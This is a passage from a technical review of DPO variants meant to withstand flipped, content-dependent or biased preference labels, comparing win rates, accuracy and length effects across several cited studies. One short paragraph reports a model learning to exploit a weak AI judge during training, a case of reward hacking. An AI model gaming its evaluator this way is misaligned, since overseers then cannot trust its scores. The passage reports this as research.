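Cho and colleagues ran their main noise test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with one pass over UltraFeedback, β = 0.01 and Skywork as the judge. The opponent was DPO trained for one pass on unflipped labels. These are the win rates on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts:

| Method | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
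| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO are clearly ahead when 20% or 30% of the labels are flipped. Smaller differences could easily be due to chance, since the standard error with 80 prompts is about 5 points. Results also vary between training runs. When Cho and colleagues trained on unflipped labels with three random seeds, PLC-DPO's win rate on Vicuna had a standard deviation of 7 points. DPO averaged only 41.3% against the DPO run used as the opponent, so that run happened to do better on these prompts than DPO typically does.

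This test has no cDPO result, but it includes a method named rDPO, which fell from 49.4% at 5% flips to 26.9% at 30%. However, the paper cites work by Park and colleagues on separating length from quality for this baseline, and it cites Chowdhury and colleagues only in its review of earlier methods. It's unclear which loss the researchers ran, so the figures shouldn't count against Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO.

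A further test used Qwen2.5-7B and two other preference datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k. The opponent was DPO trained on the same labels, flips included:

| Method | Nectar, no flips | Nectar, 20% | Nectar, 30% | ORPO-mix, no flips | ORPO-mix, 20% | ORPO-mix, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | 46.0 | 49.4 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
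| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |

The opponent got worse as flips were added, so the rising figures don't mean that flips improved the models. They do show a benefit specific to flips, since PLC-DPO roughly tied with DPO on the original labels of both datasets and took a clear lead only when flips were added. ROPO did the same on ORPO-mix, but on the original Nectar labels it lost about three comparisons in four.

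Cho and colleagues also replaced some UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally rated answers and picked each winner at random, so these labels carry no information about quality. As the share of such pairs rose from 0 to 30%, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%.

### Why the tests disagree about rDPO

Training length is the best-supported explanation, because Luo and colleagues varied it within one experiment. It explains why rDPO tied with DPO in the one-pass test by Nishimori and colleagues, but not why rDPO was ahead on the film reviews after 200 steps of 16 pairs, about a third of a pass through the data. Sentiment is easy to learn, so the margins may have spread out much faster there, but this is conjecture.

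The role of β is also conjecture. For the same change in the model, a β of 0.1 produces margins ten times as large as a β of 0.01, so the losses should start to differ sooner. But when rDPO adds one unit of margin, the log probability ratio between the two responses changes by 10 at β = 0.1 and by 100 at β = 0.01. The larger β could therefore make a real difference between the losses harder to detect, because the text would change less.

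The opponents also differ, which makes the raw win rates hard to compare. With 30% flips, DPO's win rate fell by 3 percentage points on each dataset in Nishimori and colleagues' test and by 15.5 points in Luo and colleagues' two-pass experiment. If win rates follow the Bradley-Terry model, converting them to log-odds removes most of the effect of the opponent's strength. The drops in log-odds are 0.21 on HH-RLHF, 0.14 on UltraFeedback and 0.64 in the two-pass experiment. Flips seem to have hurt DPO more in the longer training run, even after this adjustment.

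Different judges may explain part of that gap. A reward model always picks the answer with the higher score, so a small but consistent difference wins every time, while a chat model used as a judge may be less consistent in close cases. Cho and colleagues checked some of their results without flipped labels using a second judge. Against DPO on Vicuna, PLC-DPO won 76.9% of comparisons according to Skywork and 61.3% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On AlpacaEval 2, another set of prompts, its lead over ROPO was 2.4 points with Skywork and 0.3 with Claude, although Claude judged only 200 of the 805 prompts.

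The "clean" labels are not equally clean across experiments. In the film-review test, the classifier supplied both the labels and the final score, so the injected flips were the only errors. In UltraFeedback, 22.9% of the original labels differ from Skywork's judgments, according to Cho and colleagues. Random flips of 10, 20 and 30% raise that disagreement to 28, 34 and 39%. An rDPO model given only the injected rate may therefore correct too little when Skywork scores it. This is a guess, since some of the disagreement must come from Skywork's own errors or from close calls.

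### Better than clean labels without finding the flips

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO won about 54% of comparisons against DPO trained on unflipped labels. Undoing the injected flips can't explain all of this, because a method that reversed every flip would recover the original dataset, and DPO trained on that dataset would score 50%.

In the comparison by Luo and colleagues described earlier, PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would by chance, though the comparison was slightly unfair to that method. RW-DPO corrected a flipped pair 2.4 to 3.2 times as strongly as a clean one, yet it won no more often than PLC-DPO. RW-DPO flagged only about 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13% of the unflipped ones, and the average flipped pair kept a reliability weight of just over 0.9.

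The evidence that PLC-DPO can find flipped labels is mixed. In the self-confirmation test by Cho and colleagues, a flipped pair had a higher flipped weight than an unflipped pair 73% of the time. In their hard-pair corruption test, the figure was 29% at 5% flips, 49% at 20% and 59% at 30%. Chance would give 50%, so at 5% flips PLC-DPO tended to give flipped pairs a lower flipped weight than unflipped ones.

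A more likely explanation is regularization: these losses keep the model from fitting individual labels too closely. A flipped label and an unusual but correct one both go against the patterns the model has learned, and fitting either takes some memorization. A loss that limits how closely the model fits such labels can help without identifying which are wrong. This should matter most in the second pass, when the model sees every label again. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 6 points after one pass to 20 after two, while with no flips it shrank from 11 points to 4.

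Plain label smoothing is also a form of regularization, but it doesn't have this effect. At 10% flips, PLC-DPO put an average weight of 11% on the reversed labels and cDPO put 10%, but PLC-DPO won 53.7% of comparisons and cDPO 43.9%. cDPO spreads the reversed weight evenly, while PLC-DPO concentrates it on pairs with low margins, which weakens labels that contradict the model's ranking and keeps training on those that match it. The sigmoid loss also weakens labels that strongly contradict the model's ranking, which may be why it too did better than DPO when no flips were added.

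The rival explanation is that PLC-DPO corrects errors in the original UltraFeedback labels, or at least labels that Skywork classifies as errors. Its ablation on the original labels is compatible with this. Lowering the weight of uncertain pairs without reversing any labels raised the average win rate against DPO to 53.4%, while the full method reached 59.0%. Held-out accuracy can't show which explanation is right, because the held-out labels come from the same source and presumably contain the same kinds of errors.

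The ties with DPO on the original Nectar and ORPO-mix labels fit either account, since those datasets may have fewer errors to correct or fewer odd labels to memorize. For the injected flips, researchers could test this directly by switching off PLC-DPO's corrections on those pairs alone, since they know which labels they flipped. If the win rate stayed the same, that would mean finding the flips had not improved it.

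## Experiments with flips that depend on the responses

When label errors depend on content, the amount of damage a loss can repair depends on both the flip rate and which pairs are mislabeled. In simulations, losses that give less weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions undo most of the harm from flips on easy pairs, but very little of the harm from frequent flips tied to an irrelevant feature. FA-DPO has produced much larger gains, but the flips in that test followed nearly the same kind of rule that FA-DPO fits.

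### FA-DPO's test

Xu and colleagues planted flips in UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. A logistic model with random starting weights gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as length, and they reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. They adjusted the weights until the intended share of pairs, from 10 to 40%, passed this threshold. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, for one pass and measured how often it ranked unflipped test pairs correctly. For the win rate, DeepSeek-V3 compared its answers to 1,000 prompts with those of the same model before preference training. These are the UltraFeedback results, in percent:

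| Loss | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 53.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 57.8 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 54.1 | 66.8 | 67.3 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 69.8 |

With 40% of labels flipped, every loss except FA-DPO ranked test pairs about as accurately as chance. But cDPO and ROPO won about as often with the flips as without them, and FA-DPO won more often. FA-DPO's lead over ROPO at 40% flips was 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.

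DPO's win rate also varied erratically. It was 67.0% with no flips, 56.4% with 20% of pairs flipped, and 64.4% with 40% flipped. Because the noise model starts from random weights, each flip rate may have affected a different kind of pair, and some kinds may have more effect on what the DPO-trained model writes. The results without flips also come from a larger training set, since Xu and colleagues removed pairs with close scores before adding flips.

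On HH_Golden, where the winning responses are much better than the losing ones, flips hurt both measures badly:

| Flip rate | DPO accuracy | Accuracy if DPO learned every flip | DPO win rate | FA-DPO accuracy | FA-DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 88.7 |
| 10% | 93.5 | 89.1 | 34.1 | 99.2 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 79.3 | 30.0 | 98.1 | 82.9 |
| 30% | 73.3 | 69.6 | 21.1 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
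| 40% | 58.6 | 59.8 | 26.9 | 98.8 | 78.6 |

The third column shows the accuracy DPO would have if it ranked pairs outside the flipped region as well as before and reversed its ranking inside that region. DPO's actual accuracy is within 5 points of this prediction at every flip rate. For UltraFeedback at 40% flips, the same calculation gives 53.6%, compared with the observed 51.9%. DPO seems to have learned the planted errors as if they were a real preference.

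With 40% of HH_Golden labels flipped, cDPO and rDPO ranked pairs about as badly as DPO, with accuracies of 60.9% and 56.8%. But their win rates, 49.1% and 54.1%, were about twice DPO's. Modest differences in win rate deserve some caution. With ε = 0, rDPO is the same loss as DPO, yet with no flips rDPO won 77.3% of comparisons and DPO won 87.0%. Either rDPO used a positive ε on unflipped data, or training runs vary by as much as 10 points.

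Xu and colleagues also trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as the judge. With 40% of labels flipped, the results were:

| Loss | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, win rate | Mistral-7B, accuracy | Mistral-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.0 | 56.1 | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| cDPO | 65.7 | 56.1 | 63.2 | 34.6 |
| rDPO | 64.0 | 55.9 | 63.1 | 36.7 |
| ROPO | 66.6 | 50.3 | 64.4 | 36.4 |
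| FA-DPO | 78.9 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 59.0 |

Here FA-DPO is far ahead on both measures. At 20% flips, it beat the next-best loss's win rate by only 0.6 points on Llama and 6.6 points on Mistral.

### Why the test suits FA-DPO

The rule used to add noise flips every label on one side of a threshold and none on the other, so the flip rate ε is 1 in the flipped region. Losses that assume a rate below one half learn the reversed ranking there, while FA-DPO can flip those labels back.

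FA-DPO's regression also has the same logistic form as the noise model. To make the match less exact, Xu and colleagues gave it only the two length features whenever they flipped labels deliberately. It still reached 98.8% accuracy on HH_Golden with 40% of labels flipped, which suggests that length alone was enough to locate most of the region where labels were flipped.

Difficulty alone would not produce this pattern. A labeller who can't tell which of two long answers is better will guess, and a guess reverses the clean label half the time. Labellers will be wrong more often than that only if they have some reason to prefer the worse answer. The test therefore measures whether a loss can undo a consistent mistake on a recognizable kind of pair, not how FA-DPO copes with flip rates that range from, say, 5% on easy pairs to 45% on hard ones.

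Other simulated noise has the same problem. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) studied simulated robots that learn from comparisons between two short movements. One of its noise models reverses every label on the pairs whose estimated rewards are closest. In another, the flip probability can reach 1 as the two movements become more alike, although a labeller who saw no difference would guess right half the time.

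In most of these settings, methods with no protection against noise did better than RIME, which filters out suspected flips. But content-dependent flips weren't always harder than random ones. On a walking task, RIME performed better when the flips were on pairs that differed greatly in the force applied at the joints than when they were random.

### Flips on easy pairs and flips tied to a feature

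Luo and colleagues added two kinds of content-dependent flips to their simulation. The first represents careless mistakes. It reverses 5 or 10% of all labels, but only on easy pairs, where the true margin is at least 3.5. The second makes flips more likely as a feature that has nothing to do with quality increases. The table gives the angle between the estimated and true preference weights, in radians:

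| Method | Easy pairs | Feature, 10% flips | Feature, 20% | Feature, 30% | Feature, 40% | Feature, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on true labels | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.150 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.645 | 1.016 | 0.591 |
| rDPO | 0.147 | 0.278 | 0.427 | 0.647 | 1.016 | 0.592 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.093 | 0.250 | 0.386 | 0.627 | 1.021 | 0.571 |
| RW-DPO | 0.092 | 0.242 | 0.376 | 0.625 | 1.022 | 0.566 |

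On easy pairs, RW-DPO removed about 80% of the error that the flips had added, and the exact likelihood did nearly as well. Wrong labels on easy pairs are easy to detect. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and less than 1% of the correct labels, while PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the correct labels. Discarding the labels that fit worst gave an angle error of 0.095, so this kind of mistake doesn't require an elaborate method. rDPO barely helped, because it never reduces a label's weight when the label contradicts the model.

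When flips depended on a feature, RW-DPO removed only 6% of the added angle error on average. It removed 28% at a flip rate of 10% and nothing at 40%, where Luo and colleagues report that no method recovers the direction. The average angle was 34 degrees for DPO, 32 for RW-DPO and 9 for true labels. RW-DPO reduced the total error from 0.666 to 0.526, mostly by correcting the size of the weights. Its total error was lower than the other methods' by a statistically clear margin, but most of the error that the flips added remained.

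The researchers chose each method's settings using clean labels on a fifth of the comparisons. If the angle error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, training on that clean fifth alone would give an error of about 0.31, lower than any method in the table achieved at flip rates of 20% or more.

### Why skewed features matter

These results come from experiments with skewed features. With Gaussian features, flips tied to an irrelevant feature changed DPO's direction no more than random flips did.

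To see why, suppose that response A would win 50% of comparisons if every label were correct, whether the irrelevant feature is high or low. If labellers flip 40% of labels where the feature is high, they turn as many of A's wins into losses as losses into wins. A still wins 50% of comparisons, so the feature is not correlated with winning in the labels.

Now suppose that the features are skewed, so that A leads by a lot in a few pairs and trails slightly in most. It deserves to win 40% of the time. Where the feature is high, the flips raise its observed share to

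0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48,

while its share stays at 0.40 where the feature is low. DPO then learns that the feature favours A.

This exact mechanism is less likely in real preference data. The features of a pair would normally be differences between its two responses, and putting the responses in random order makes every difference symmetric around zero. But an imbalance can still arise without skew if a feature relates to quality differently on easy and hard pairs, as length did in the earlier example of 60 hard pairs and 40 easy ones.

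### Flips driven by the reward gap

Labellers may also make most of their mistakes on pairs of nearly equal quality. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, compared such mistakes with random flips on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, both at a noise level of 40%. In the content-dependent version, the better response wins with probability

σ(α × reward gap),

where a lower α means noisier labels. Their own method, PORT, weights individual positions in the text instead of whole pairs. It lowers the weight of a position when the losing response's token there is unusually probable under the model compared with the winning response's token. The safety rate in the table is the share of answers that a classifier marked as safe, and GPT-4 judged the win rate, in percent, against the model before preference training:

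| Method | Safety rate, random flips | Safety rate, reward-gap flips | Win rate, random flips | Win rate, reward-gap flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.38 | 0.38 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| cDPO | 0.43 | 0.40 | 57.6 | 54.8 |
| rDPO | 0.44 | 0.40 | 58.4 | 55.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.48 | 0.44 | 61.8 | 58.5 |
| PORT | 0.53 | 0.49 | 65.9 | 62.5 |

DPO did equally well with both kinds of noise, but each of the other methods lost about 3 points of win rate when the flips depended on the reward gap. rDPO's lead over DPO shrank from 5.0 points to 1.8, and cDPO's from 4.2 to 1.3.

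One possible reason is that the formula for the noise is a Bradley-Terry model with every reward multiplied by α. DPO therefore fits these labels correctly and, given enough of them, learns rewards in the right order but too small. A developer could restore their scale by multiplying β by α. Since the order needs no correction, a loss designed for random flips is less useful here. The remaining gains may come from regularization.

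But the evidence for this pattern is weak. Both measures come from the same 100 prompts, so each safety rate has a standard error of about 5 points. The win rates are at least as uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues dropped comparisons on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. When plotted against the safety rates, the win rates for all methods and both kinds of noise also fall within about 0.6 points of a single straight line. Two separate judgments of 100 answers would normally differ more than that, so the win rates shouldn't count as independent support.

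A high safety rate also doesn't mean the answers are good. In one example, a user asks how to take their sister for a walk by the river and push her in. PORT's answer, which the classifier marked as harmless, doesn't address the question and is about Mother's Day instead.

### How simulated errors compare with real ones

Research on image classification gives another reason for caution about planted errors. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) point out that most simulated content-dependent noise comes from weak classifiers or abstract formulas, so nobody knows what made a given example hard. They instead degraded the images, for example by blurring or darkening them, and used several models' answers as noisy labels.

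On CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, labels made this way were closer to human disagreement than those of an existing benchmark. At a noise rate of about 11%, their distance from the human labels was 0.13 to 0.15, compared with 0.18 for the benchmark, where 0 means identical. Islam and colleagues also found that two popular methods for training on noisy labels failed on some of the new datasets but not on the older benchmark at similar noise rates. A loss that passes a test with 40% of the labels flipped may therefore fail when a different 40% are flipped.

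Researchers could run a similar test on preference pairs by showing labellers only the first 200 words of each answer, or by giving them 20 seconds to decide. The researchers would then know the cause of the errors without having to choose a formula for them.

Tests on the errors already in preference datasets are less conclusive. Xu and colleagues also ran FA-DPO without planted flips, using all six of its features to model whatever errors the original labels contained. On UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 4.8 points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was no better. Both the training and the test labels came from GPT-4's ratings, so the gain in accuracy may partly mean that FA-DPO predicts those ratings better. On HH_Golden, FA-DPO led DPO by 0.7 points in accuracy and 1.7 points in win rate.

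*RLTHF* improved DPO by reversing suspicious human labels before training. It reports that annotators' mistakes in HH-RLHF and TL;DR are mixed in with the examples that are hard to label. If so, real errors are more like flips on close pairs, which no loss can reliably identify from a single label, than careless flips on easy pairs, which RW-DPO can find. The experiment changed the data and kept the loss the same, so it doesn't show which loss handles these mistakes best. Researchers could test this by having ordinary annotators and careful experts label the same pairs, training with each loss on the ordinary labels, and scoring the results against the experts' choices.

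## Experiments with biases that labellers share

When labellers share a bias, cDPO and rDPO change how strongly a model learns it, but neither removes it. Few experiments test this directly, and those that do have flaws. Two other approaches have removed more of the bias. One specifies in the loss which attribute the labellers favour, and the other uses a small set of human labels to correct an AI labeller.

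### cDPO and rDPO with a planted preference for length

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback data in which 30 or 50% of the pairs rewarded length. For these they took pairs with a very large difference in length and named the longer response the winner. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 150 prompts with those of the model before preference training:

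| Loss | Win rate, 30% biased | Tokens per answer, 30% | Win rate, 50% biased | Tokens per answer, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2 | 407 | 35.5 | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2 | 372 | 43.3 | 426 |
| cDPO | 33.5 | 366 | 29.4 | 361 |
| rDPO | 57.0 | 450 | 58.3 | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9 | 363 | 46.2 | 352 |

With 50% biased pairs, rDPO's answers were 54 tokens longer than DPO's, and cDPO's were 57 tokens shorter. These differences fit the earlier arithmetic for shared errors, in which rDPO strengthens the majority's preference and cDPO weakens it.

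rDPO also had the highest win rate, by a margin too large to be chance. GPT-4 may have rewarded the extra length, but length can't explain the whole ranking, since DPO wrote longer answers than IPO at 30% and won less often.

The cDPO result may be wrong. The paper's formula for cDPO swaps the two weights, putting ε on the observed winner. Code written that way would train the model toward the losing response, which would also produce shorter answers and a low win rate. Other formulas in the same appendix contain misprints, so the code may be correct. Afzali and colleagues don't state which flip rate cDPO and rDPO assumed in this test. They also describe the biased pairs as ones in which the winner was already much longer. If so, the labels on those pairs may all be correct, and length may have looked important only because of how the pairs were selected.

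CNRPO, the paper's own method, needs extra data known to contain the bias. It first uses this data to teach the model to write at length whenever a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. During main training, it adds to the margin the model's preference for the winner when the trigger is present, so a label the bias already explains has less influence.

A second test reversed 5, 10 or 15% of labels so that they favoured harmful answers. A reward model scored the results for harmfulness, where lower is better. At 15%, cDPO scored 3.28, DPO 3.67 and rDPO 3.96, but at 5% the order was reversed, with rDPO at 3.38, DPO at 3.51 and cDPO at 3.76. CNRPO scored best at every level, from 2.54 to 2.94. When the data contained both biases, cDPO and rDPO with a setting of 0.2 scored within 0.11 of DPO.

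### DeDPO, which corrects an AI labeller with human labels

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied an AI labeller whose errors follow a pattern. They worked with image generators, which a version of DPO can train on pairs of images. People had labelled 1,250 of the 5,000 pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, labelled the rest. On a held-out sample, Qwen agreed with people about 80% of the time. When they disagreed, Qwen tended to favour the artistic style named in the prompt, while people tended to choose the more photorealistic image, even if it ignored part of the prompt.

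DeDPO starts with the average DPO loss on all 5,000 pairs, using Qwen's labels. On the 1,250 pairs with human labels, it computes the loss once with the human labels and once with Qwen's, and adds the difference:

DeDPO loss = AI loss on all pairs + (human loss − AI loss) on the human-labelled pairs.

This is the kind of correction that ABC-Align builds on, and Qwen's bias cancels on average if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample.

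The DPO loss is linear in the label, so the three terms can be merged into one loss with a new target for each pair. Let z be the human label and a the AI label, each equal to 1 if response A wins and 0 if B wins. A pair without a human label keeps the target a. A pair with one gets

a + 4(z − a),

where 4 is the ratio of all pairs to human-labelled pairs. If the person and Qwen agree, the target is simply their label. If the person chooses A and Qwen chooses B, the target is 4.

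Suppose people prefer A in 100 similar pairs and Qwen gets 20% of them wrong. Of the 75 pairs without a human label, 60 have a target of 1 and 15 have a target of 0. Of the 25 with a human label, 20 have a target of 1 and 5 have a target of 4. The targets add up to 60 + 20 + 20 = 100, the same total as if every pair had a human label.

The gradient weight of a pair is its target minus σ(d), so a pair with a target of 4 has a weight of at least 3 however large the margin becomes. The loss on such a pair therefore has no lower bound, a weakness DeDPO shares with rDPO. But DeDPO adds this extra weight only to pairs where a person has contradicted the AI, while rDPO adds a smaller amount to every pair.

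Pham and colleagues compared DeDPO with label smoothing, IPO and Dr. DPO, which they describe as a worst-case loss. They also repeated the test with 20% random flips in place of Qwen's errors. The table gives the average PickScore, a reward model's estimate of human preference, for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Loss | Qwen's labels | 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
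| Label smoothing | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| IPO | 21.52 | 21.51 |
| Dr. DPO | 21.63 | 21.66 |
| DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.72 |

Label smoothing, IPO and Dr. DPO all beat DPO on random flips and all lost to it on Qwen's labels. The result on random flips agrees with earlier tests on text by Wu and colleagues, in which Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of pairs correctly after 40% random flips, compared with 55.3% for cDPO. Here, each of the three losses scored almost the same with both kinds of error, and the order changed because DPO did 0.22 better with Qwen's errors than with random ones. Qwen's mistakes may fall mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm, so a robust loss would have less to correct.

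DPO trained on the 1,250 human labels alone scored 21.76, so discarding Qwen's labels would have worked better than keeping them and using any of the three robust losses. Collecting more of Qwen's labels didn't help either. As their number rose from 3,800 to 98,800, DPO's score went from 21.71 to 21.69 and DeDPO's from 21.91 to 21.89.

Some of DeDPO's advantage probably doesn't come from correcting bias. With labels from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time, DeDPO still scored 21.90. Labels that poor carry almost no information, so the score should have stayed near 21.76. DeDPO's large targets may have moved the model further from its reference. The results on the larger SDXL model fit the theory better. There, DeDPO scored 22.57 with CLIP's labels, the same as DPO on human labels alone, and 22.83 with Qwen's. On a second dataset, DeDPO and DPO scored within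 0.03 of each other on both models with Qwen's labels.

PickScore was also trained on human preferences, so it may favour photorealism as people do. If so, moving a model from Qwen's preferences to human ones raises its score even where Qwen's choices were more faithful to the prompt.

### Missing tests with language-model judges

DeDPO's comparison doesn't include rDPO, and it uses images. For text, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) shows how an AI labeller's bias reaches the trained model. Reward models labelled the pairs, and Gemma 2 was trained on them with DPO. With one reward model, the average answer grew from 1,323 to 1,669 tokens, and bold text became more common. With another, it grew to 1,538 tokens. Editing the neurons in that second reward model that respond to surface features reduced the average only to 1,511. Two corrections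 aimed at length shortened the answers much more, sometimes to below their length before training. The experiment did not include cDPO or rDPO.

A model can also learn to exploit an AI judge during training. Lamparth and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning experiment in which a weak language model checked answers against a list of criteria. A stronger panel of judges rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at first and 65% by the end.

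Many of the earlier tests of cDPO and rDPO used UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels but scored the results with other AI models, which may share GPT-4's preferences. A direct test would train models with each loss on a language model's labels, then have people who don't share that labeller's biases judge the answers.

### BA-DPO, which puts the bias into the loss

Ferrara and colleagues add the labellers' bias toward the declared attribute to DPO's margin. With g(y) again equal to 1 for responses that have the attribute, the loss is

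BA-DPO loss = −log σ(d + θ[g(W) − g(L)]).

Training fits the bias θ along with the language model. Labels that the bias can explain get less weight in the gradient, and labels that go against it get more. At d = 0 and θ = 1, for example, a pair's gradient weight is 0.27 if only the winner has the attribute, 0.73 if only the loser has it, and 0.50 if the responses don't differ in the attribute.

In the earlier length example, 62 of every 100 labels favoured the longer answer. At θ = 0.49, each of those 62 labels has a weight of 0.38 and each of the other 38 has a weight of 0.62, so the two sides cancel. The model stops learning about length from these pairs but still learns from pairs whose answers are similar in length.

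The labels don't determine how the shared preference is divided between θ and the model, so the split depends on which of them learns faster. Ferrara and colleagues give θ its own optimizer with a high learning rate. When they quadrupled the learning rate of a small language model trained with LoRA, BA-DPO removed 72% of one planted bias instead of 93%, although θ ended up almost the same.

### Planted preferences for names

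To test the method on a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to UltraFeedback responses, using first names from published studies of discrimination. Sixty simulated annotators relabelled the pairs. On average they favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans, each by about 1.0 in log-odds, though a third of them leaned slightly against the latter. The reference policy gave each group of names roughly equal probability. The figures below are the probabilities of the favoured groups after training:

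| Method | Women's names, 0.5B model | Black-coded names, 0.5B | Women's names, 8B model | Black-coded names, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Worst-group reweighting | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| BA-DPO, one θ per attribute | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of DPO's shift, while the judge's scores stayed about the same. Worst-group reweighting, which gives more weight to the group of annotators that the model currently fits worst, removed only 4 to 18%. It addresses disagreement between groups, and on women's names every group had the same bias.

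EM-DPO, which infers types of annotator and trains a model for each, barely reduced the preference for women's names. It put 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators into one type. It removed 61% of the shift toward Black-coded names, but only by mixing in a model with the opposite bias.

Separate bias parameters for each annotator made little difference to the trained model. They correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 and 0.98 and predicted individual votes better. But the language model's input doesn't identify the annotator, so the model can only learn what the annotators have in common.

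The developer must also know every bias that matters. In a run with only the preference for women's names declared, the probability of Black-coded names stayed at 0.99. BA-DPO also removed 28% of the declared bias, compared with 89% when both preferences were declared. The model had concentrated its signatures on Black women's names, so the undeclared preference for Black-coded names also sustained the preference for women's names.

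This test favours BA-DPO because the simulated votes follow exactly the formula that its loss assumes. The reference policy is also nearly balanced, so returning to it is the right answer. The table gives probabilities over a fixed list of names, which differ from what the model writes. In sampled answers at 0.5B, the share of signatures with Black-coded names was 79% for the reference policy, 100% for DPO and 91% for BA-DPO, so BA-DPO removed less than half of DPO's shift. The sampling method discards unlikely first tokens, which favours groups whose names begin with the same few fragments.

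A DPO model that has absorbed a bias can be repaired without new labels. Ferrara and colleagues took the 0.5B model's own signed answers, swapped the names, and trained on each pair in both orders with a fixed θ. The first setting reached only 0.74 for women's names and 0.75 for Black-coded names. After calibration, the averages were 0.50 and 0.47.

### Real annotators and longer answers

MultiPref records which of 227 real annotators gave each label. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it won 73% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues declared this difference as the attribute and measured the average length of the trained models' answers:

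| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Share of DPO's increase removed | Tokens, 8B | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0% | 378 | 0% |
| BA-DPO, one θ | 341 | 45% | 344 | 50% |
| Length penalty, α = 0.005 | 311 | 77% | 317 | 89% |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 383 | −7% |
| Worst-group reweighting | 390 | −6% | 381 | −5% |

BA-DPO removed about half of the increase, and a third model, Mistral-7B, gave a similar result. The cutoff of 1.5 is one likely reason the rest remained. Under it, a response 40% longer than its partner counts as equal in length, so the model can still learn to favour length from such pairs.

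DPO may also lengthen answers by itself. Lamparth and colleagues describe an argument that DPO sums log ratios over tokens, so the total depends on length even if labellers don't care about length. SamPO samples the same number of tokens from both responses to remove this effect, but its answers were longer than DPO's, so the argument doesn't easily explain these results.

The length penalty comes from Park and colleagues, who call it R-DPO, a name easily confused with rDPO. It adds α times the winner's extra length in tokens to the margin, which resembles BA-DPO with a bias fixed in advance. For two responses 300 tokens apart, α = 0.005 adds 1.5 if the winner is longer and subtracts 1.5 if it is shorter. At d = 0, labels for the longer response then have a weight of 0.18 and labels for the shorter one 0.82. If 73 of 100 labels favour the longer response, the total push is 13 towards the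 longer response and 22 towards the shorter one, so the penalty overcorrects.

The held-out labels show the same overshoot. At 0.5B, DPO predicted annotators' choices 13 points better on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs. The gap was 2 points for BA-DPO and −4 for the length penalty. Ferrara and colleagues interpret the negative gap as a preference for the shorter response. At the published setting of α = 0.02, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the judge scored them below the untrained reference policy's. Markdown formatting appeared in 70% of answers, compared with 62% under DPO, so suppressing the length bias had strengthened the formatting bias.

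The strength of a bias in the labels is a poor predictor of how much a model will amplify it. Annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, yet DPO increased the use of Markdown by no more than the variation between runs. DPO still predicted labels about 7 points better when only one response used Markdown than on other pairs. BA-DPO closed this gap at 0.5B parameters and halved it at 8B.

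### Is the longer answer better?

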